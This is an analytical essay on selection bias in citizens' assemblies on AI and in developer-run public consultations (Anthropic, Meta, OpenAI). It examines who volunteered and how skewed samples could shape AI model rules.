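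Both experiments suggest that a skew in opinion makes a panel seem less legitimate to people whose views it goes against. Lafont draws a similar lesson from a Northern Irish survey by Pow, van Dijk and Marien, which found that people were more willing to accept a panel's conclusions if they thought its members were "like them". People saw any ordinary citizen as like them when the comparison was with politicians. Once the researchers named the issue, people wanted some members who shared the trait that mattered for it and others from the opposing camp.

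Telling people that a panel is representative seems to do little to raise their trust in it. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 3,000 people in Finland read about a real 33-member climate jury. Half read that its members represented the population as well as possible in age, gender, education and place of living, and the other half read only that there were 33 citizens. Overall trust in the jury was about the same in both groups. On six separate questions, the description of the members raised only the belief that the jury could represent diverse views and the belief that politicians would listen. Reading one of the jury's recommendations, on making climate-friendly food cheaper, raised trust by about a third of a point out of ten. That effect is also small, and all the variations together accounted for only about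 1% of the differences in trust between people.

Two other studies had similar results. *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics?* reports experiments in three American states. Information about a panel's design did not make it seem more legitimate, and hearing about balanced testimony may have lowered trust. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice across 42 policy issues, using 2,376 respondents. Advice from an assembly made a decision seem more legitimate than no advice did, but experts and written consultations had a larger effect. Stressing that an assembly was representative made no noticeable difference.

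People may assume that a randomly chosen panel is representative until somebody tells them otherwise. That would explain why reassurance adds little and why Germann's exact figures did so much damage, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Graham also found that advice did not make people on the losing side more willing to accept the outcome, whereas in Germann's study, a representative panel made them much more willing. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022), which reports an earlier Irish experiment, suggests one reason why results vary. It found that panels improved perceived legitimacy mainly when politicians followed their recommendations.

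More evidence on real panels should come from two experiments whose results do not appear to have been published yet. The Lisbon Citizens' Assembly chose members without quotas or reserved seats, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* shows that they had more formal education and more white-collar jobs than the city's population. In the accompanying experiment, some people are told about an assembly with the same class mix as the Lisbon assembly, others about one that matches the city, and the rest about one whose class mix is not given. The researchers expect trust to weaken when people learn that most members are well off. Sipma and Jacobs are testing the reverse case in *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy* by telling people how closely the Dutch climate assembly matched the population on four demographic traits and on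 opinions about climate change.

None of these experiments describes a panel that gives disadvantaged groups extra seats. It is unknown whether the public would see the extra seats as a bias or a correction.

### Approval without knowledge

The Brussels panel also shows how little people may know about a panel they approve of. In June 2018 researchers surveyed the 336 volunteers who had not been drawn, and 209 replied. Because they had volunteered, they had more reason than most to follow the panel's work, yet 51% said they had not followed it and 62% had not read its final report.

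About 61% of respondents were still satisfied with the results, and 53% wanted the recommendations turned into law. Only 64 people in the whole survey had read the report, so at least 49 of the 113 who thought the panel had made good decisions had not read it. Some of the 49 may have seen the proposals in the news. Respondents viewed the members less favorably, and 48% thought they had pursued their own interests instead of the common good.

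Of those who replied, 40% agreed that the members accurately reflected the diversity of Brussels and 9% disagreed. The rest gave a middle answer or none. But the panel had only five members with no more than primary schooling, while a panel matching the population would have had nearly fifteen. Judging by its published questions, the survey did not mention this, and 88% of respondents had higher education. Respondents who knew only that there had been a lottery could easily have agreed.

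Approval therefore can't show that a panel is representative, because people can only judge what they have heard about. In the Luxembourg experiment, all seven groups rated the same assembly, with the same members, but the ratings among sceptics and enthusiasts differed depending on which fact the researchers mentioned.

Ratings also depend on factors unrelated to who the members are. Pilet (2023), using surveys in 15 Western European countries, found that support for citizens' assemblies depends on whether people expect to like the result. Support was highest among less educated people who doubted their own political competence and resented elites. These are some of the people least likely to accept an invitation, so their approval could make a panel look legitimate even if other people filled their seats.

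Surveys of approval also miss many people who decline invitations. Germann's respondents came from a standing online panel, and the Brussels respondents had volunteered twice.

Lafont makes the more basic point that whether citizens ought to defer to a panel has to be settled by argument, not by a survey of their feelings. Organisers can still use surveys to predict the effects of publicity, which gives them an incentive to publicise only the flattering facts. Luxembourg's organisers, for example, could have truthfully announced that the share of nationals in their assembly matched the population exactly, and left out that 80% of the members were satisfied with the government that had convened them. Judging by the experiment, the announcement would have won over some sceptics.

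## Who served on lottery assemblies about AI

Organisers of assemblies on AI also publicise how well their members match the population. Belgium's foreign ministry, for example, describes recruitment for its 2024 panel under the heading "A representative panel". Records from four AI assemblies allow a partial check of such claims. All four balanced their members on demographic traits, and the Swiss one also considered political orientation, but none lists attitudes to AI among its quotas.

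| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Snohomish County, 2026 | North Rhine-Westphalia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 16,200 | 7,000 | 15,000 by post, about 250 by hand | 5,000 |
| Willing to serve | 1,170 (7.2%) or 1,070 (6.6%) | 177 (2.5%) | – | 376 (7.5%) |
| Members | 60 | 40 | 29 (about 40 planned) | 78 (80 planned) |
| Traits balanced | Language, region, age, sex, socio-economic situation, origin, right to vote in European elections | Canton, sex, education, age, political orientation | Age, gender, race or background, place of residence | Age, gender, origin, size of municipality, education |
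| Attitudes to AI balanced | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Time | 3 weekends | 2 weekends | 3 weekends | 7 or 8 days, some online |
| Pay | €320 | – | $500 | – |

A dash means that the published accounts do not give the figure.

The Belgian government published two different figures for the number of volunteers. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, the panel's final report from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, gives 1,170 volunteers and a response rate of 7.22%, while the ministry's web page gives 1,070. One is probably a typing error, and the response rate fits 1,170.

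Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* gives the number of volunteers for North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. The acceptance rates there and in Belgium are within the range of recent national assemblies on other topics, so AI does not seem to deter many people. The Swiss rate is much lower, but the Swiss organisers also recruited differently.

### Who could get a letter

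The Belgian organisers bought addresses from a data company instead of using the population register. The company's database covered three million residents, about a quarter of the population. The organisers sent half the letters to people in a less favourable socio-economic situation, because they expected this group to volunteer less. A third of the letters went to people aged 16 to 24, many of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time.

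People with higher education got 28 of the 60 seats (47%) when they were due 41%, and people with lower secondary schooling or less got 10 (17%) when they were due 22%. The organisers had nearly 20 volunteers per seat, so they should have been able to meet almost any target. The gap may have arisen because they balanced the panel on socio-economic situation and did not list education as a separate criterion.

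People aged 16 to 24 filled 23 of the panel's 60 seats, far more than their share of the population, and this skew was deliberate. It is a defensible way to give new voters a hearing, but it is hard to reconcile with the Belgian Presidency's statement that the panel's messages "reflect the current perception of AI among Belgian citizens", because young people may well use AI more than older people do and expect different things from it.

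The organisers of the North Rhine-Westphalia assembly first drew 20 towns and municipalities, then 5,000 people from their registers, according to the nexus Institute's *Citizens assembly on intergenerational public services*. The institute, which helped to run the assembly, lists four days of meetings in Düsseldorf and three online. Mehr Demokratie counts eight days, perhaps because it includes the day the members presented their recommendations.

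In Snohomish County, the organisers combined the voter file with tax records. Their director explains in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* that they also hand-delivered about 250 letters to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Those letters made up less than 2% of the total. The published accounts do not give the number of replies, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate or tell how much choice the organisers had when they drew the panel.

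### Forty members or twenty-nine?

Even the size of the Snohomish assembly is uncertain. In January 2026, *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald, said the organisers wanted about 40 members. The National Civic League, whose Civic Genius programme organised the assembly, says in *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* that 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May. New America's invitation to an online discussion of the assembly also gives 40.

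But KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, by a local radio reporter who spoke to the assembly, puts the membership at 29, as does Cascade PBS (2026), the station's partner in the coverage. The voting figures support 29 rather than 40. A recommendation needed 80% to pass, and one failed with 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29 (79.3%) if every member voted. No whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%.

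Forty people may have started and 11 left, a dropout rate of 28%, or only 29 may ever have come and some pages still give the planned number of 40. KNKX reported that 29 people met over three weekends, which favours the second explanation. If 11 people did leave, their departure could have unbalanced the group, and the published accounts do not break down the final membership by trait.

The failed recommendation was that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. Of the 29 members who voted, one more in favor would have been enough to pass it. If different people had accepted the invitation to serve, the result on this question about the value of people's work could easily have changed.

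### From 7,000 letters to 40 members in Switzerland

The Swiss assembly has the best records of the four because its organisers surveyed people when they invited them. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the process. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva.

The Swiss statistics office supplied the addresses of 7,000 randomly chosen people aged 16 and over in the French-speaking part of the country, balanced by age and sex. A letter invited them to fill in a short online questionnaire about AI, where they could also offer to attend the assembly. Of the 7,000, 734 (10.5%) answered the questionnaire. Of those, 177 said they were interested and free on all four days, which was 24% of respondents and 2.5% of everyone who got a letter.

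The organisers then gave each volunteer a selection probability, adjusted so that the panel would come as close as possible to their targets for all the traits at once. When someone they had drawn said no, they drew a replacement from the remaining volunteers in the same way. They report the make-up of the group at each stage:

| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 734 | 177 | 40 |
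| University-level degree | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Politically left (0–3 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The political percentages leave out people who did not answer that question, including three of the members.

About 27% of the graduates who answered the survey volunteered, compared with 22% of the other respondents. A gap that size would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so these rates give only weak evidence that graduates were more willing to volunteer. About 15% of respondents on the right volunteered, compared with 25% of everyone else, a gap slightly less likely to arise by chance.

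The clearest difference is geographical, with about 37% of respondents from Vaud volunteering, compared with 21% of those from elsewhere. The assembly met at EPFL in Lausanne, which is in Vaud, so the obvious explanation is that Vaud residents had a shorter journey. On these figures, living near the venue had a larger effect on volunteering than having a degree.

The draw then reduced the graduates' share from 49.2% to 37.5%, which is lower than their share of the survey respondents. The right was still slightly underrepresented, with three of the 37 members who gave a political position, one fewer than would have matched the survey. In a group of 40, such gaps amount to one or two people. Jura, one of the smallest cantons in the region, had eight members, while Geneva had six. The EPFL AI Center attributes such imbalances partly to a few refusals and the luck of the draw.

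This comparison covers only the second of two steps at which people selected themselves. The organisers knew the education and politics of the 557 people who dropped out between the survey and the offer to serve, but the published figures contain no information about the 6,266 who dropped out between the letter and the survey. If graduates were also more likely to fill in the survey, 44.0% was already too high. The EPFL report does not give the share of graduates in the region's population, so readers can't tell whether the final 37.5% is too high, too low or about right.

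The organisers also describe the members' regular participation in popular votes as a sign of "strong social and democratic anchoring". Regular voting may be a good quality in a panel, but it also reflects the usual skew towards people who take part in politics, and the selection criteria did not include it.

### What 734 replies can establish

Of the survey respondents, 70% wanted public authorities to control the development of AI strictly, and 12% disagreed. An assembly or a government might want to quote that as the view of French-speaking Switzerland. But the replies alone say very little about the 7,000 people invited. Applying the worst-case bounds, with 10.5% responding and 70% of them in favour, gives

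lowest possible share = 0.70 × 0.105 = 7%

highest possible share = 0.70 × 0.105 + 0.895 = 97%

The true share is very unlikely to be close to 7% or 97%. It could be 7% only if all of the roughly 514 people who favoured strict control answered the survey, while only about 3% of the other 6,486 did. It could be 97% only if all of the roughly 220 people who did not favour strict control answered, along with fewer than 8% of those who did favour it. Nothing known about surveys suggests that people's opinions on regulation affect whether they answer so strongly. Many of the people who did not answer must have lost the letter, missed the deadline or had no time, whatever they thought about AI.

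A twofold difference in willingness, as in the Good Council's recruitment, is a more realistic limit. If people who favour strict control were between half and twice as likely to answer as everyone else, their share of all those invited would be between 54% and 82%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most people want strict control, but not that 70% do. The most popular view in the survey, supported by 90% of respondents, was that AI systems should always tell people they are dealing with a machine. The same limits put support for it among all those invited between 82% and 95%.

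The EPFL AI Center attributes the low response to short deadlines and to "the technical nature of the topic", which it thinks may have discouraged people who did not feel familiar enough with AI. This second reason is a guess, but it is plausible and fits the feeling of incompetence that Jacquet found among people who declined panels on other subjects. Still, 53% of those who answered said they were not very familiar with AI or not familiar at all, so feeling unfamiliar did not stop everyone.

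If the organisers are right that people who felt familiar with AI were twice as likely to answer, then about 31% of the people invited felt familiar with it, compared with 47% of those who answered. The survey would then greatly overstate familiarity, but its result on regulation could still be close. For example, if 80% of unfamiliar people and 59% of familiar people wanted strict control, that would produce the survey's 70%, and correcting the mix would raise the total by less than four points. The organisers could check how much the two groups differ, because the same people answered both questions.

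Other features of the survey may have shaped the answers. People had to reply online, which probably excluded some of those who use digital tools least, so the share who had used an AI tool, 87%, is likely to be too high for the population. (The Belgian organisers also let people register by phone and post.) A university organised the survey, and people who distrust universities may have been less inclined to answer. This may have raised the share of respondents with high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, which was 57%, compared with 10% for technology companies.

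### Does AI itself decide who volunteers?

People may be more willing to give up several weekends to discuss AI if they know it well, use it regularly or fear it. The Snohomish assembly included members of each kind. KNKX spoke to a software engineer who used AI every day and hoped his background would help the county become more efficient. A school behavioural specialist joined because she was "very against AI". Another member had hoped to "basically just stop everything". Some members worked in AI, and others arrived without knowing what a large language model was.

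These are anecdotes, and reporters seek out people with strong views. But the anecdotes suggest a kind of self-selection that is easy to miss. Suppose 30% of a county likes AI, 30% dislikes it and 40% doesn't much care. If 8% of those who like AI and 8% of those who dislike it accept, but only 2% of the indifferent do, the pool will be 43% in favour, 43% against and 14% indifferent. The average attitude in the pool matches the county's, yet the indifferent have lost almost two-thirds of their share. A discussion between two committed camps could go quite differently from one in which the largest group is undecided.

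The topic can also attract people for reasons that have little to do with AI. North Rhine-Westphalia's assembly was about old age as much as technology, and many of its members had worked in healthcare or looked after relatives, according to Mehr Demokratie. One was a 43-year-old carer for people with dementia, who had not gone to university and at first thought the invitation was a joke. Members like these know what a care robot would have to do. They may also care more than most people about reducing the workload in nursing homes, and the assembly recommended using robots widely there.

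Acceptance rates can't establish whether attitudes to AI affect who volunteers, but the Swiss organisers have better evidence. Their questionnaire asked about people's familiarity with AI, their use of it, their feelings about it and their specific fears, and 177 of the people who answered then volunteered. The published comparison of respondents and volunteers covers canton, education and politics, but none of these questions. With groups of this size, comparing the answers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap in familiarity, but would probably miss a small one.

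That would still leave out the nine in ten who never answered. To learn about them, organisers could phone or visit a random few hundred and ask three or four of the same questions. More than half of the decliners Jacquet contacted agreed to a long interview, so many people might agree to a short call.

An experiment could test how the topic affects who responds. North Rhine-Westphalia's organisers could have invited half of the 5,000 to an assembly on living well in old age and the other half to one on AI in old age, since the assembly's question covered both. If the second letter drew more people who use AI every day, mentioning AI would be the cause. Both groups would need honest information about the full topic before committing, so organisers should count who replies at first and who stays after hearing more.

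A poll that anybody can join would be less useful as a benchmark, because people who take an open poll about AI have selected themselves too, probably for some of the same reasons as people who volunteer for an assembly. Cascade Business News' *Central Oregonians' Voices to be Heard on AI Impacts* describes plans for a lottery assembly on AI in autumn 2026, with a poll and discussions open to all residents beforehand. The organisers intended to balance the assembly on political views as well as age, geography and income, which goes further than the published criteria in Snohomish County.

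### How the Belgian panel changed its mind

The Belgian organisers measured their members' attitudes to AI, but not those of the other volunteers. They gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel, asking them to rate statements from a published scale between 1 (complete disagreement) and 5 (complete agreement).

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
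| There are many useful applications for AI | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Members also rated their interest in AI, which averaged 4.2 before the panel and 4.3 afterwards.

The Belgian Presidency warns that these figures apply only to the panel's members and can't be generalised. It gives no figures for the Belgian public, so we can't tell whether members began with typical views. The first row is some evidence that they did not. If all 60 members answered, an average of 4.9 means that at least 51 agreed completely that AI has many useful applications. The statement is easy to agree with, but near-unanimity before the first discussion would be surprising in a random sample that included people who dislike AI. Members were nevertheless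 more worried about AI than trusting of it.

By the end, trust had risen by more than a point and the fear for jobs had nearly vanished. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI after their four days, and that change was statistically significant. Unlike the Good Council study, neither comparison included people who had volunteered but not been drawn, although Belgium had about 1,100 of them and Switzerland 137. Without such a group, we can't separate the effect of the panel from that of other events in the meantime. Even if the panel did change members' views, the choice of speakers could explain this as easily as a better understanding of AI.

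Petit and Oleart (2026), who both watched the Belgian panel in person, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the choice of speakers was a problem. They use "citizenwashing" for a process that makes policies appear to have public support without giving the public any real chance to challenge them. In their account, the organisers took the development of AI for granted and stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and critical voices from trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. A moderator interrupted a member who asked why talks on defence kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in war.

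Their most serious charge is that the organisers, worried by how critical of AI the members had been early on, changed the line-up of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. If so, the rise in trust partly reflects the organisers' efforts to produce it. The panel's own final report supports the general concern, since it lists a Microsoft representative among the seven members of the committee that oversaw the process.

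Petit and Oleart are less convincing about the outcome. They argue that the panel's conclusions largely matched existing European Union (EU) policy, and that private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships dominated its economic proposals. But the members also warned that monopolies in AI could endanger democracy, raised the idea of a tax on robots and asked whether the current economic model was viable. According to FPS Foreign Affairs, they thought deepfakes deserved a higher risk level than the EU's AI Act gave them. Petit and Oleart acknowledge that agreement with policy doesn't prove anyone steered the members towards it. Both scholars were already critical of such panels, and their observations can't show what the members would have concluded after hearing from different experts.

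In the Swiss organisers' exit survey, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average. An EPFL professor had given the introduction to AI. High ratings suggest the speakers were neutral in what they said, but members can't easily tell which arguments nobody presented.

### What the assemblies were asked

The four assemblies had very different tasks, and only some of them gave members much room to say what they valued.

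Belgium's assembly had the broadest remit. The organisers asked members how AI should develop in Europe, which risks and opportunities it brings for society, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. They wanted a "vision" instead of detailed recommendations, partly because technical advice would soon be out of date. This invited statements of value, and the members said that AI should help workers without replacing them, that nobody should be left behind, and that a human should always take part in decisions.

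The Swiss members could choose their own issues. They narrowed eight groups of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals. Many concern institutions, such as a new federal office for AI, a label for human-made work and a levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs. The values behind them appear mostly in the preamble, where members ask that people remain free not to use AI and warn against treating it as human.

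Snohomish County asked a narrower question. In the National Civic League's original announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the assembly was to consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". That wording takes efficiency as the aim, though members also discussed shared values, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. They recommended that people always make the final decisions and that staff disclose when AI has helped to answer a resident's email. When some members wanted to discuss the environmental cost of data centres, facilitators steered them back to what the county controls. Those members wrote their own list of recommendations, which the organisers agreed to print as an appendix.

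North Rhine-Westphalia's question left members the least room. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, the state parliament asked how digital progress and AI can support a self-determined life into old age, even for people who are ill or need care. The parliament had already set the goal and assumed that technology could serve it. Members could still set conditions, and they recommended a chatbot for questions about care only if local people were also available to help.

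None of the four assemblies was asked to write rules for how a general-purpose AI model should behave. The Swiss motto, "AI, good servant, bad master", probably came closest. Members used it to call for limits on AI systems' power to decide things on their own. The motto states a value clearly, and many people who ignored the invitation letter might agree with it. But a developer following it would still have to work out whether an AI assistant that picks the cheapest flight and books it is serving its user or deciding for them.

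## Who is asked when the public shapes AI models

AI developers have asked members of the public for more specific rules than the Swiss motto. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each published a detailed account of such an exercise, and none describes drawing names from the population by lot. Anthropic and Meta recruited participants through online survey companies, and OpenAI does not say where it found its participants.

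Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own. The survey company PureSpectrum supplied a sample balanced on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance it on race because they depended on the traits PureSpectrum tracked.

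They also admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Trial runs without this filter had brought in more spam. They assumed the filter did not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people hear of a product without reading about or discussing it, so the filter probably excluded far more than 42% of adults.

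In October 2023 Meta held a Community Forum, an online Deliberative Poll on how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta chose four countries, where 1,545 people discussed 38 proposals in video groups over a weekend.

The people OpenAI consulted in 2025 ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec itself.

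| | Anthropic, 2023 | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 | 1,545 | About 1,000 |
| Countries | United States | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 19, with about a third of participants in the United States |
| Source | PureSpectrum, a survey company | YouGov's opt-in online panels | Not stated |
| Entry requirement | Had read about and discussed generative AI | Had expressed interest in a baseline survey | Could read English |
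| Balanced or weighted on | Age, gender, income, geography | Age, gender, education, and race in the United States | No quotas stated |
| Use of the results | Trained an experimental model | Published them for companies, researchers and governments | Changed parts of the Model Spec |

None of the three recruitment descriptions mentions participants' pay. The last entry for Meta comes from the company's own announcement, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024).

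Meta has since held two forums on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers the first, held in October 2024 with nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The second, in November 2025, involved 503 people in India and the United States. Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere joined Meta in running it, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, and the Collective Intelligence Project developed a round of its own global survey alongside it.

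Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the 503 people a "representative sample". Chang and colleagues described the 2023 participants the same way, though they came from opt-in panels, so readers can't tell from the label whether participants were invited at random.

### What an online panel hides

Organisers of a lottery panel know how many letters they sent, so they can work out how many people declined. People join an opt-in panel after finding the survey company's website or an advertisement, and nobody counts those who could have joined but didn't. The organisers therefore have no record of this first round of self-selection.

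Meta's figures look good when only the later rounds are counted. YouGov interviewed 16,344 panel members, of whom 5,476 (34%) were interested in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and 1,545 came, a turnout of 39%, which is far above the acceptance rate of any recent national assembly. Chang and colleagues also give a rate of 9.4% of everyone interviewed, which is slightly too low because the organisers held back 1,502 interested people as a control group. If they had invited everyone interested and 39% had come, the rate would have been 13%.

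Even the 13% figure doesn't account for people who choose not to join YouGov's panel. If, hypothetically, one adult in 20 were willing to join such a panel, the forum would have attracted about 0.65% of the public (0.05 × 0.13).

Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the participants "highly representative" and say the results apply to each country's general population. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the participants as "scientific samples". The argument for representativeness rests on weighting, which corrected the samples for age, gender and education, and in the United States also for race.

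Weighting did not correct for experience with AI. Among American participants, 59.5% had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024), which surveyed a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, found that 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in July 2023 and 23% in February 2024. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, but other chatbots are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 36 points. Age or education alone cannot explain it either, because only 43% of adults under 30 and 37% of people with advanced degrees had used ChatGPT by February 2024.

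This skew matters because American users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to support letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. If 60% of participants but only 20% of the public were users, the forum would have overstated support by 8 to 12 points (0.4 × 20 and 0.4 × 30). If counting users of other chatbots raised the public share to 30%, the error would have been 6 to 9 points. Opinions in Brazil and Germany depended less on whether people used chatbots, so the same skew would have distorted the results less there.

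The share of Americans who use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026), so a sample with 60% chatbot users would be less unusual now. But people who tried chatbots early may also be among the first to try AI agents, the subject of Meta's later forums.

Chang and colleagues compared participants' opinions before the weekend with those of the control group. The two groups differed significantly on three of about 36 proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, roughly as many as would be expected by chance. In Germany, they differed on 13.

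German participants averaged 3.77 out of 10, and the control group 4.83, on whether informed users should be free to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. About 40% of the invited Germans came. If the control group was typical of everyone who was interested, the invited people who stayed away must have averaged about 5.5 (0.4 × 3.77 + 0.6 × 5.5 ≈ 4.8), so those who gave up a weekend to attend were clearly more cautious on this question.

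This check covers only the last step, because everyone in the control group had also joined YouGov and expressed interest. YouGov interviewed another 10,868 people who were not interested. If it also asked them about the proposals, their answers could show how much the second step, expressing interest, mattered. YouGov's records can't show how much joining mattered, because they have no answers from people who never joined.

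### From a vote to a trained model

A skewed sample affects a model only if the skew persists through several later steps. These steps are easiest to follow in Anthropic's exercise, because Huang and colleagues describe each one.

The researchers first wrote 21 example rules, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles it used to train Claude. Participants then submitted 1,127 statements of their own, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules they considered irrelevant. One rejected rule would have had the AI report illegal activity, which the researchers said the model couldn't do. Participants never voted on rules that only people outside the sample would have thought of, however popular those rules might have been.

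Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most 139 for each remaining statement. Software then sorted the voters by their votes into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports.) If votes on a typical statement split in the same proportion, about 49 came from the smaller group. When 85% of 49 people agree, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so chance must have decided some of the close cases.

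The researchers gave each statement a score for agreement across the groups:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which means about 85% agreement in each group if the two groups agree equally. They acknowledge that there was no "true" threshold. A longer constitution would have included more contested ideas.

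They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, the training method they used, a model compares pairs of responses against these instructions, and its choices are used to train the final model. The votes have no further influence, so a principle with 99% support counts no more than one that only just qualified. A small skew in the sample can therefore have a large effect if it makes a principle qualify, but otherwise it has none.

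About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more stress on objectivity and on making responses accessible, including to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested than a model trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well in language and maths.

But the public's model was slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions, by two or three points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be impartial even if they aren't, so a model that follows their rules won't necessarily reflect their opinions.

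It is less clear whether the model followed those rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. Training could weaken or strengthen a skew that remained after the vote.

### Majority rule or agreement across groups

The rule for keeping a principle decides which kinds of skew get through. Suppose 41% of the public support a principle, and supporters are 1.5 times as likely to take part as opponents. Out of every 100 people, the 41 supporters then carry as much weight as 61.5 people would, against 59 opponents:

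61.5 / (61.5 + 59) = 51%

A majority rule would keep this principle, although most of the public oppose it. If supporters were 1.5 times as likely as opponents to take part, any principle backed by more than 40% of the public would pass. A principle would need more than 60% if opponents were 1.5 times as likely to take part.

Suppose the participants fall into two opinion groups, 65% in group A and 35% in group B, about the same proportions as in Anthropic's exercise. The table applies both rules to four invented principles, using the support participants express. The last principle is the one that 41% of the public support.

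| Principle | Group A | Group B | All participants | Score | Majority rule | Cross-group rule (0.723) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit uncertainty | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Keep | Keep |
| Never joke about illness | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | Keep | Drop |
| Favour disadvantaged users | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 | Keep | Drop |
| Refuse to discuss religion | 60% | 34% | 51% | 0.20 | Keep | Drop |

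Majority voting produces two errors here. It keeps the rule on religion only because that rule's supporters were keener to take part, and it keeps the rule on disadvantaged users even though most of group B opposes it. The second result is an error only if a principle should be acceptable to both groups, which some people would dispute.

The cross-group rule is much harder for keen supporters to exploit. A score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in each group, even if the other group is unanimous. If supporters are 1.5 times as likely as others to take part, that corresponds to about 64% agreement among people in the wider public who think like that group. Group size also doesn't affect the score. If people in group B are half as willing to take part as people in group A, their views still count equally, provided enough of them vote to form a group.

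The drawback is that popular principles can miss the threshold. A rule against joking about illness fails despite 80% support in both groups. If opponents are more willing than supporters to take part, even a principle with 85% support in both groups can appear to have only 79% and fail. The resulting list tends to contain principles that hardly anyone minds and to offer little guidance on questions where people disagree.

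The rule also cannot protect people who are absent. Suppose 90% of both groups think the AI should remember personal details from earlier conversations, which gives a score of 0.81. Only 30% of a third group, who avoid chatbots and online surveys, would agree. If they had taken part and the software had recognised them as a group, the score would have been 0.24. The filter in Anthropic's exercise turned away anyone who had not been reading and talking about generative AI, and the need to sign up for online surveys may have excluded others like them.

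### When the company has the last word

OpenAI put more steps between the participants and the result. It built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that used the Model Spec to rank the same answers the participants ranked. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

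OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce these disagreements, using a reasoning model to propose them in one approach and a researcher in another. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. The company says changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted. Participants did not vote on the final wording.

This review limits the damage a skewed sample can do, because staff can reject a proposal that looks unrepresentative or unsafe, but they can also reject one that most of the public want. OpenAI had trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so some of the 80% agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec. The company also chose the prompts, so participants could comment only on the situations it showed them. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection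 bias.

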